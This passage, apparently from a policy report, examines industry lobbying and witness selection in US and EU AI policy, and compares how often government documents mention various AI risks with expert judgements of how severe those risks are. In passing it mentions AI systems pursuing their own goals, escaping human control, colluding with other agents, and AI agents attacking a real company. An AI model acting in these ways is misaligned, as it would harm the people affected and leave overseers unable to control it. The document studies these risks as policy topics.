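Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for industry influence in 100 news stories about the EU's AI Act and three of the AI summits. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 249 cases fitting patterns of capture, and that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the dominant arguments. But news stories that quote executives complaining about regulation are better evidence of what the executives wanted than of what officials believed.

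### Knowledge that only the company has

Suppose a congressional aide wants to know whether a new chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company that built the chatbot has tested it and employs the people who can interpret the results, so it is the best-informed source. It also has the most to lose from a worrying answer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant companies, which are "not disinterested".

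The aide cannot ignore the company, because much of what it says will be true. The former staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials who had worked to prevent cybercrime. The witnesses mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer, and a listener without their training would struggle to tell the two apart.

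A company can also mislead without saying anything false. The experts' examples included OpenAI, which disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and companies that publicised only responsible uses of their products. Governments could hire their own specialists, but private companies pay more, according to a policy brief from Mila. Borrowing staff from those companies builds governments' knowledge but raises worries about the staff's loyalties.

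Some of the deference has little to do with knowledge. One expert said executives dismiss outside specialists as "old" and claim that the people who build AI understand it too well to be afraid. An EU think tank employee thought elected officials sometimes echo an executive's views because they want to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

Companies also gain access by spending money on lobbying. Fortune (2026) reports that 11 technology companies spent $20 million on US lobbying in the first three months of 2026, including $7.1 million by Meta. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' earnings from AI work at almost $130 million in a single year. The expert who described executives' disdain for outside specialists also said that elected officials feel obliged to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub.

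### Who testifies before Congress

Hearings are better evidence of whom legislators want to hear from, because committees choose the witnesses. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You classified 755,540 people who testified to congressional committees between 1960 and 2018. Executive-branch officials made up 25 per cent. Another 17 per cent came from companies, trade associations and farm groups, and 8 per cent came from think tanks and universities. Less than 3 per cent were private citizens.

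Committees often cannot be sure of a witness's expertise or politics, but they can easily see who employs the witness. They can therefore rely on the employer's name in place of the witness's own reputation.

Who gets invited also depends on the purpose of the hearing. Committees exploring a subject without a bill invited more academics, think tank researchers and officials, while those promoting or assessing a bill turned more to trade associations, unions and membership groups. Scientists therefore have their best chance of an invitation early, when an issue is getting onto the official agenda, and membership groups have theirs closer to a decision.

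Invitations also reflect the aims of the committee's chair, who has the final say over most witnesses. When the president belonged to the other party, committees invited fewer executive-branch officials and more researchers from outside government. Congress's own expertise also affected whom committees invited. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. The committees that had relied most on internal advice then called far fewer technical witnesses, perhaps because they had lost the staff who knew whom to ask.

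These data end before the main debates on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six later Senate hearings, all titled "Oversight of AI" and held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses fall into these groups:

| Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and the chip maker Nvidia | 5 |
| Smaller companies that make or detect synthetic media | 3 |
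| News publishers and broadcasters | 3 |
| University professors | 5 |
| Former insiders at OpenAI, Google and Meta | 4 |
| A state election official | 1 |

Businesses and their associations supplied 11 of the 21 witnesses, a much larger share than in Ban and colleagues' data. Their interests differed, though, and the publishers came to complain about how AI companies were using their work. No witness represented a union or a civil rights group, and none came as a member of the public harmed by AI. Six hearings by one subcommittee are a small sample, and other committees may have chosen witnesses differently.

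### Seven meetings to one

Industry met the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did in 2023, according to a widely repeated figure from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten.

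The group published this count in November 2023, so it does not cover the whole year. In a later article, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the corporate share of meetings for 2023 at 78 per cent, compared with 87 per cent in the first count, but did not break down the remaining 22 per cent. Even if civil society had all of those meetings, industry had about three and a half times as many. The true ratio was probably higher than that, but it may have been below seven to one.

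Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI from January to mid-October 2023. Two-thirds were with industry and one in ten with civil society. The rest included meetings with academics, public bodies and lobbyists the researchers could not classify.

Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear?*, counted 27,523 Commission meetings on all subjects, not just AI, since December 2024. NGOs took part in 16 per cent of them. According to the campaign group The Good Lobby, companies and trade associations accounted for 69 per cent, and the NGO share had been 22 per cent in the Commission's previous term. The fall is hard to interpret because new rules in December 2024 made more than 1,400 officials publish their meetings, so the two figures cover different people.

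More companies than NGOs lobby in Brussels, so industry would have more meetings even if officials treated every organisation alike. In Kergueno's data, companies and business associations outnumber NGOs by 1.7 to one among registered organisations (47 per cent to 27 per cent), but they have 4.3 times as many meetings. The gap was wider still on the Commission's effort to "simplify" its rules, which affects AI. Business groups had 84 per cent of the responsible commissioners' meetings on it in 2025, and civil society had 7.8 per cent (The Good Lobby 2026, citing Corporate Europe Observatory).

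The technology industry's annual spending on Brussels lobbying has also risen, to €151 million, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). MLex (2025) reports in *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025.

### What a company with 22 employees achieved

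The last months of negotiation on the AI Act give some idea of what companies gained, which meeting counts cannot show. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, general models that other companies build products on. Google and Microsoft wanted the law to concentrate on risky uses instead. Microsoft also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles.

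Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the weakening of the European Parliament's proposed rules on foundation models mostly to two European start-ups. Mistral AI had only 22 employees, but its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and President Emmanuel Macron invited the company to dinner. Germany's Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November. France, Germany and Italy then opposed strict rules on foundation models. In December negotiators dropped most of the duties the Parliament had proposed. They kept transparency rules, with stricter requirements only for models trained with the most computing power.

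Mistral could hardly have outspent Google, but it had a well-connected advocate in Cédric O and could present itself as Europe's answer to OpenAI, which gave it standing that an American company lacked. However, the French government already wanted a national AI industry, so Mistral may have supplied arguments for a position that ministers preferred anyway. In 2022, while in office, O had said "we need more regulation". His new job or the release of ChatGPT may have changed his mind.

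Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared industry positions with the Commission's proposals to loosen its digital laws, including the AI Act. Seven of the eight main changes closely matched industry positions, according to The Good Lobby. Companies could have persuaded the Commission, or officials worried about growth could have reached the same view themselves.

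### Which views survived into the AI Act

The Commission held a public consultation in 2020, before it proposed the Act. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compared 326 papers from that consultation with the law adopted four years later. Lake used software to assign each sentence to a theme by keyword. For example, "dignity" counted towards fundamental rights and "certification" towards standards. Lake then sorted papers with similar themes into six groups and measured how closely each group matched the Commission's initial policy paper of 2020 and the final Act.

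All the groups matched the Act less well than they had matched the policy paper, but some lost more than others:

| Main emphasis of the group | Typical members | Loss of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Standards, oversight and risk assessment | Companies, universities, NGOs and public bodies | Smallest |
| Fundamental rights | Mostly NGOs | Intermediate |
| Innovation, or low costs for business | Start-ups, large companies and business associations | Largest |

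Lake's explanation is that a law has to state who must do what, and who will check. A demand for "human-centred AI" gives drafters very little to work with. Arguments about rights did better when they proposed a ban or a requirement for human oversight. Appeals to innovation survived mainly in specific measures, such as supervised schemes for companies to test new products.

The result is plausible, but the method partly produces it. "Regulation" is one of the keywords for the governance theme, and the phrase "this Regulation" appears throughout the AI Act, as it does in other EU regulations. Any such law would therefore look closer to the papers about governance. The caption on Lake's chart of the results also contradicts the text about which values mean closer agreement. Lake acknowledges that similarity does not show influence.

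The finding that business groups lost the most similarity and Corporate Europe Observatory's account of a victory for technology companies can both be right. The papers date from 2020, before anyone was lobbying about ChatGPT. Companies failed to make growth the organising idea of the law, but they could still narrow particular duties. Removing the words "independent experts" would barely change a count of themes, but it would affect who checks a powerful model.

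The need to propose specific legal rules is discouraging for groups without lawyers. For example, a tenants' association might object to software that landlords use to score applicants. If it wrote that algorithms must respect human dignity, officials might agree and do nothing. A more usable submission would propose requiring landlords to disclose the score, keep it for a year and have a person review each refusal, with fines from a named authority. To draft that, someone has to know which article to amend, whether the authority has the power to impose fines and how the duty fits with data protection law. Someone also has to redo the work each time negotiators change the text.

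Lake suggests that consultations should prompt people to say who would carry a duty and who would enforce it. That would take little effort and would help small groups. Partnerships can also help. For example, a Harvard law clinic turned the concerns of the campaign against autonomous weapons into legal arguments.

### Face analysis and the government's own tests

Outsiders can also persuade officials by measuring a harm in a way that others can check. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. None of the products misclassified more than 0.8 per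 cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

The three companies reduced their errors. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found a similar gap in Amazon's software in 2019, Amazon objected that guessing somebody's sex is different from recognising who they are. Dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter defending the work. Eminent scientists thus lent their reputations to less established researchers, although the results did not depend on their reputations.

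In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photos. Many wrongly matched photos of two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the people were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between these groups.

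NIST tested how well software recognized faces, while *Gender Shades* had tested how well it guessed a person's sex. That difference made NIST's work useful to critics, because the results showed that the software that police use to identify people could also have racial gaps in accuracy. The tests did not settle the dispute about Amazon's product, because Amazon had not submitted its software.

Several rules followed, with quite different links to the measurements.

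| Date | Rule | Link to the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco bans its agencies from using face recognition | After *Gender Shades* but before NIST's report; based on wider objections to surveillance |
| March 2020 | Washington State makes suppliers allow independent tests for accuracy and unfair differences between groups | Close: the law requires the kind of test that the researchers ran |
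| April 2022 | Virginia limits police to software that NIST has evaluated and that performs similarly across demographic groups | Direct: the law names NIST's testing programme |

The state senator who sponsored Washington's face recognition law also worked for Microsoft, which supported the bill. The law is therefore evidence of influence by the company as well as the researchers. Virginia's law replaced a near-total ban on local police use of face recognition. Official testing gave critics a standard to enforce, but it also helped make the technology acceptable again.

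IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of face recognition to American police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. NIST's report had been public for six months by then. Measurements like NIST's probably helped bring face recognition into the debate over policing, but the protests better explain why the companies acted when they did.

### Parents before the Senate

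Personal testimony can gain a hearing for a harm that nobody has measured. On 16 September 2025, three parents addressed a Senate subcommittee chaired by Republican Josh Hawley. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. An anonymous mother said her son had harmed himself after using the same service and had survived.

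None of the three parents claimed technical expertise, but they knew their children and had records of what the chatbots had written. Raine and Garcia had also used these records in lawsuits. The records can prove what a chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

California's legislature passed the best-known law from this period a few days before the parents spoke in Washington, so the hearing did not produce it. Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025. It requires companies to have procedures for dealing with talk of suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Garcia had campaigned for the bill in California, so her account may well have helped it before the hearing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots the same day, which limits how much influence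 one can credit to the parents' story.

The Senate hearing has a closer link to a federal bill. Six weeks later, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Even here, the direction of influence is uncertain. Hawley was already a critic of technology companies and chose to hold the hearing, so the parents may have strengthened a campaign he had planned. Five days before the hearing, federal regulators had also ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots.

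Sympathy does not guarantee a law either. In 2024 bereaved parents campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly concerned social media. The Senate passed it 91 to 3, but the House did not vote on it that year.

### An advocacy group that closed

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington nonprofit, held many meetings but had little public reputation. It campaigned for about two years against catastrophic risks from AI and closed in 2025. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for government.

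The group's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff, or about four a week, and ran eight briefings. A former employee says congressional offices accepted the group's edits to three draft bills, one of which gave a safety office wider powers. The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in press releases. These achievements are modest. Congress did not adopt the group's licensing system, and the former employee admits that nobody really knows how much difference the group made.

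The immediate reason the group closed was a lack of money, which the former employee attributes partly to the group's mistakes. It hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members amid disagreements about direction. People familiar with the donors thought these problems mattered most, which persuaded the former employee to give them more weight.

The former employee also blames donors' priorities, estimating that advocacy received less than 3 per cent of the money spent on AI safety. Research is a safer gift, since a poor paper only wastes money, while a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. American tax law also gives no deduction for gifts to groups that mainly lobby. The former employee was asking readers to donate to similar groups and so had a reason to stress these obstacles, but the account is more believable because it admits the group's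 own failings.

Congressional staff were willing to meet the group, so its closure is not evidence that they doubted its credibility. Its more serious problem was convincing donors, whose money an advocacy group needs for the years it takes to persuade others. It also closed at an unlucky time, the year before AI systems attacked real companies and senators from both parties backed safety tests.

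### How far each actor's risk got

The table compares these cases with those of the scientists, governments and campaigners who raised other risks.

| Actor | Main source of standing | Risk raised | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent AI scientists | Research record and prizes | Loss of control, extinction | Loss of control entered summit declarations in 2023 and 2024 and official scientific reports; extinction did not enter the Bletchley Declaration |
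| Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | The university's name and an early start | Extinction | Helped establish the vocabulary that companies and officials now use |
| AI companies | Knowledge of their own systems, economic importance | Lost innovation, falling behind rivals | Negotiators cut proposed duties on general-purpose models from the EU's AI Act |
| Governments hosting summits | Control of the programme and guest list | Misuse and loss of control (Britain), unequal access (India) | Prominent in each host's declaration, without binding duties |
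| Human Rights Watch | Record on earlier weapons treaties, links to other groups | Autonomous weapons | UN talks since 2014, but no treaty |
| Buolamwini and Gebru | Measurements that others could check, followed by related official tests | Unequal errors in face analysis | State laws that require testing |
| Bereaved parents | Direct experience and chat records | Chatbots' harm to children | A California law already under way, and a federal bill |
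| Center for AI Policy | Persistence and skill in drafting bills | Catastrophic risk | Edits to three draft bills |

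## Which risks government documents leave out, and whether credibility explains it

Every risk in that table reached officials to some degree. To find risks that did not, researchers need to compare government documents with a full list of risks.

### What 684 federal documents mention

Hung and colleagues made this comparison for the United States. Their 684 documents came from an AI policy archive at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and include bills, executive orders and agency guidance. Each had its last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They used the 24 risks in *The AI risk repository*.

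A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on its coverage of each risk. A score of 1 meant no mention, and 2 meant a brief mention without specific measures. A document scored 3 if it set out measures with clear procedures, which usually took at least a paragraph. A document counted as covering a risk only if it discussed the risk itself, so a bill that created an oversight office did not count as covering governance failure unless it described how oversight might fail.

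Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that set out concrete measures. For the concentration of power, breadth is 3 per cent (21 of 684) and depth is 5 per cent (1 of 21).

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with concrete measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
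| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | – |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or setting off a chain of failures. AI welfare concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

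Scoring errors could distort the small counts most. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports an initial comparison of five language models with six human reviewers, on only six documents. Ten missed documents would raise the count for concentration of power by almost half but hardly change the count for security flaws. The figure for competitive dynamics may be too high, because the US government produces many texts about beating China and the model may sometimes have mistaken a call to win the race for a warning about racing.

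The counts also measure attention only loosely. They include bills that Congress never passed, and a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. They leave out state laws, as well as general laws that apply to AI without naming it. For instance, a general lending law would not be among the 684 documents, even though a bank that uses AI to assess loans has to obey it. Mentioning a risk also does not by itself protect anyone. Some documents tell agencies to plan for security flaws without saying how to judge the plan.

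### Where experts see the gravest danger

The Delphi method collects experts' judgements in anonymous rounds. After each round, they see how the others answered and why, and may revise their own answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

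The table sets the five gravest risks, assuming that governments and companies take no new precautions, beside the federal document counts.

| Risk | Rank by severity | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Federal documents | Rank by documents (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1= | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 1= | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 4 |
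| Cyberattacks and weapons | 1= | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 or 160 | 10 or 7 |
| Concentration of power | 4 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 21 |
| False information | 5 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 11 |

The appendix to the federal study lists the definition of fraud beside the name of cyberattacks and weapons, and vice versa, apparently by mistake. It is therefore unclear which of the two risks has 112 documents and which has 160.

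Official attention comes closest to expert concern on competitive dynamics, although few of those 251 documents propose anything concrete. Dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could help cause mass harm, also get a fair amount of attention. The clear exception is the concentration of power, which is among the experts' top five risks but ranks 21st by number of documents. The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth.

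The concentration of power does not rank highly only because of specialists, who may exaggerate the importance of their own subject. Only 80 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in it, but Saeri and colleagues also showed everyone the whole list and asked for their three greatest concerns. The concentration of power came second: 23.5 per cent chose it, compared with 26.8 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons, which came first.

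Experts also judged how severe the risks would be if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Three of these (environmental harm, inequality and the concentration of power) each appear in fewer than 40 federal documents. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, so that estimate is less reliable.

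A mismatch with expert opinion does not prove that officials are wrong. The experts judged how dangerous the risks were across the whole world, not just in the United States, and did not say which ones governments could do most about. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than forecasters with good track records. Of the respondents who gave a region, about 79 per cent were from Europe or North America, and two were from Africa.

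### Vulnerable sectors

Hung and colleagues used the same survey to look for neglected sectors of the economy. Experts had rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The study converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector:

gap = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of documents

Experts rated finance and insurance 5 out of 5 for fraud, which is rescaled to 1.0. Finance appears in 20 per cent of the documents on fraud, so the gap is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because of the mix-up over names, the 20 per cent may be the figure for cyberattacks and weapons instead.

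A positive gap is almost inevitable. A sector that experts rate only 3, or moderately vulnerable, would have to appear in half of all documents on a risk for its gap to be zero. Many documents cover a single subject, such as military purchasing, to which banks and hospitals are irrelevant. The gaps are therefore better for ranking sectors than for measuring how much regulation is missing.

Hung and colleagues gave each sector one score by squaring its 24 gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Gaps of 0.8 and 0.2 produce a score of 0.58, while two gaps of 0.5 produce 0.5. Finance had the largest score. When the calculation also took depth into account, finance and health care had the largest scores. Both are heavily regulated under general laws that the archive leaves out, so they may be better protected than the scores suggest.

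### Other countries

American politics alone cannot explain why so few documents mention the concentration of power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and 19 countries that have influence over AI but do not build the most advanced models. Among these jurisdictions' provisions on assessing AI's risks, 21 mention fundamental rights, 21 mention cyber risks, 11 mention loss of control and five mention the concentration of power. Some of the provisions are in bills or voluntary guidance, so these counts too are evidence of governments' attention to a risk more than of protection against it.

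African governments pay even less attention to long-term risks. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. All 14 strategies heavily emphasize development. Nigeria's strategy ties AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's presents the country as a hub for the continent. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety as high in only two strategies, Nigeria's and Morocco's, and as low in six.

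Where African officials do discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and job losses. Iluobe and Selvan found that the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy and the loss of control over advanced AI were largely absent from the strategies they rated. Kenya's strategy is a partial exception because it discusses the power of technology platforms. The ratings are their own judgements, and they thank people at an effective altruism conference for inspiring some of their ideas. Readers less worried about advanced AI might rate the same strategies more generously.

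These results fit poorly with the theory that prestigious experts set the agenda. African governments rely heavily on policy documents from richer countries, and famous scientists had been warning about loss of control since 2023. Yet the African strategies hardly mention those warnings, while they often mention disinformation, which has already affected elections in Kenya. Local experience and the desire for economic growth seem to have mattered more than the fame of foreign scientists.

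### Who speaks for the neglected risks

A lack of credible sponsors does not explain why the documents neglect the concentration of power, since prominent people have warned about it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who later shared a Nobel prize, wrote *Power and Progress* about who gains from new technology and who controls it. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned in an encyclical that making AI more moral is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few". The encyclical came too late to affect the federal documents, but the economists' book had been out for more than two years when the archive's coverage ended.

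The people who warn about the concentration of power do not form a single campaign or share one proposal, however. Economists tend to want stronger competition and labour policy. Researchers at Forethought, a small institute, have written about a group using AI to seize a government. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) describes the work of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, as addressing imbalances of power between companies, governments and communities. Charli Carpenter found that issues spanning several fields have trouble finding an organisation to adopt them. The concentration of power seems to have that problem, and it lacks coordination more than prestige.

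Concern about AI's environmental harm also has well-known sponsors, including the International Energy Agency and the 58 countries that signed the Paris declaration. They have less influence with the Trump administration, but the archive also covers all four years of Joe Biden's presidency, when the government was more receptive to environmental arguments. Even so, only 38 documents mention this harm, and only two propose concrete measures.

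The explanation that the people warning of a risk lack standing fits multi-agent risks best. They are mainly technical researchers, such as Hammond and colleagues, who published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025. Few members of Congress would recognise their names. But the archive's coverage ended 11 months after that paper appeared, when companies had only recently begun to sell AI systems that act on their own, so officials may not have had time to take up the subject. AI agents have attacked a real company since the coverage ended, so documents from late 2026 onwards would be a better test.

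The risk of an AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38 documents, the same number as environmental harm. If credibility decided which risks officials mention, it should be near the top, because the people who have warned about it are the most eminent of all, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies. The count is low partly because many of the documents predate the public warnings of 2023. Hung and colleagues do not break the counts down by year, so we cannot tell how much attention rose afterwards.

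No federal document mentions AI welfare, but it is unclear whether this reflects a gap between the documents and expert concern. Experts' low ratings of the issue are weak evidence of how much they care, because the survey had no category for harm to an AI system and many experts found the questions hard to answer.

### Explanations that do not depend on the messenger

The best general explanation is probably that officials find it easier to address a risk if they already have a law or an agency for it. The United States has long-standing rules on privacy, computer security and discrimination, and all three appear often in documents on AI. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, four in five of the bodies responsible for AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and new duties usually fell on whoever those bodies already regulated. Banking supervisors, for example, were checking banks' suppliers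 long before those suppliers sold AI, and the central bank of the United Arab Emirates now advises banks to have outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

Hinton, Bengio and the company heads have warned both that AI could help people build weapons and that it could escape human control, so comparing these two risks holds the sponsors roughly constant. Governments have agencies for weapons and cyberattacks, but none for loss of control. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 federal documents, and AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38. The comparison is imperfect because security officials also worry about weapons, and because the dangerous capabilities category includes a few abilities, such as self-copying, that also matter to loss of control.

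An existing regulatory template is not enough by itself to bring a risk into AI policy, though. Governments have regulated pollution and monopolies for decades, yet federal documents rarely connect either with AI. Britain's competition authority shows that governments could make such a connection, as it has committed to monitoring the market for the large models that other AI products depend on. Schwab and colleagues found no other competition authority in their sample doing this.

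Hung and colleagues suggest that some social risks are hard to address because people disagree over values. People who agree that a system should be secure may still disagree about how much inequality is acceptable. But Americans also disagree sharply about discrimination, which appears in 87 documents and is among the risks covered in the most depth. The archive includes proposals, and one legislator can propose a bill without anyone else's agreement. Disagreement over values is therefore a better explanation for why bills fail than for why nobody writes them.

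Governments may also pay less attention to risks with no obvious victims. Someone denied a job by biased software can sue or testify, but it is hard to name anyone harmed by concentrated power. This explains which risks get concrete measures better than it explains which risks get mentioned. Toxic content, which includes sexual images of children, appears in only 38 documents, but 17 of them set out concrete measures, the highest share for any risk. Environmental harm also appears in 38 documents, but only two of them set out concrete measures. Competitive dynamics has no obvious victims, yet it appears in 251 documents.

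Companies have good reason to keep some subjects off the agenda, and Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that they try. A rule against concentrated power could break up a leading AI company, and limits on energy use could stop it building data centres. But privacy and transparency rules are expensive for companies too, and privacy risks appear in 184 documents and transparency risks in 163. Companies have little obvious reason to keep multi-agent risks off the agenda, since failures between AI systems could damage their own products. Successful lobbying might not be visible in the documents, so the counts cannot rule it out.

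Officials may also leave out a risk because older laws already cover it, which would make the neglect less worrying. Antitrust law can stop a merger between AI companies, and environmental law can limit pollution from a data centre's power supply. However, older laws also cover privacy and discrimination, and officials still wrote many AI documents about both. An old law can give officials a template or make a new rule seem unnecessary, so almost any number of documents would be consistent with one of these effects. Studying how agencies use the old laws would be more informative.

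Officials may also write mostly about the areas they run. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security and 392 mention other public administration. An agency that buys AI will worry about hackers and unreliable software even if no prominent scientist has warned about them. This helps explain why security flaws and poor reliability are among the three most common risks, but not why governance failure is also among them.

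These explanations overlap, and 24 risks are too few to separate them statistically. A single risk can easily lack a template, a united campaign and identifiable victims, as concentration of power does.

### Whether extinction warnings crowded out present-day harms

Many critics instead attribute neglect to eminent people drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

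Kayser-Bril (2026), who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, makes the strongest version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. The article argues that officials used to mean proven harms when they spoke of AI risks. Neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission document listed the collapse of society as a risk. But in September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement from that May. Moments later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design.

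The speech is good evidence that the statement reached the top of the Commission, but weaker evidence that other risks received less attention. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months later, but the Commission published its main proposal to loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and presented the changes as a way to reduce costs for business. The Act that passed in 2024 also kept its rules on discrimination in hiring and other present-day harms.

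Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics argue that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and shifts companies' public statements and politicians' proposals toward future risks, and that these effects then draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022 mainly because of ChatGPT, and that more money could pay for work on both existential risk and present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. But the point about causes is sound, and critics would need evidence that the warnings themselves reduced action on present harms.

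Loi and colleagues offer a philosophical reason to expect displacement. Some people who worry about extinction multiply its probability by the number of future lives at stake. If a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and a trillion people could live in the future, the expected gain is 10 billion lives, more than everyone alive today. No effort to stop biased hiring could produce a gain that large, so Loi and colleagues conclude that the method is bound to put extinction ahead of present harms. Counting only people alive now would not solve the problem, because the expected gain would still be about 80 million lives.

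Discrimination appears in 87 American government documents and an AI pursuing its own goals in only 38, the opposite of what we would expect if officials reasoned this way. Schwab and colleagues' figures show a similar ratio, with 21 for fundamental rights and 11 for loss of control. Present-day harms have therefore not disappeared from official documents, but these totals cannot show whether discrimination would have appeared in more documents if nobody had warned about extinction.

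### Testing distraction on the public

Experiments can answer that kind of question for the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

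Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People in every group considered those harms more likely than existential ones.

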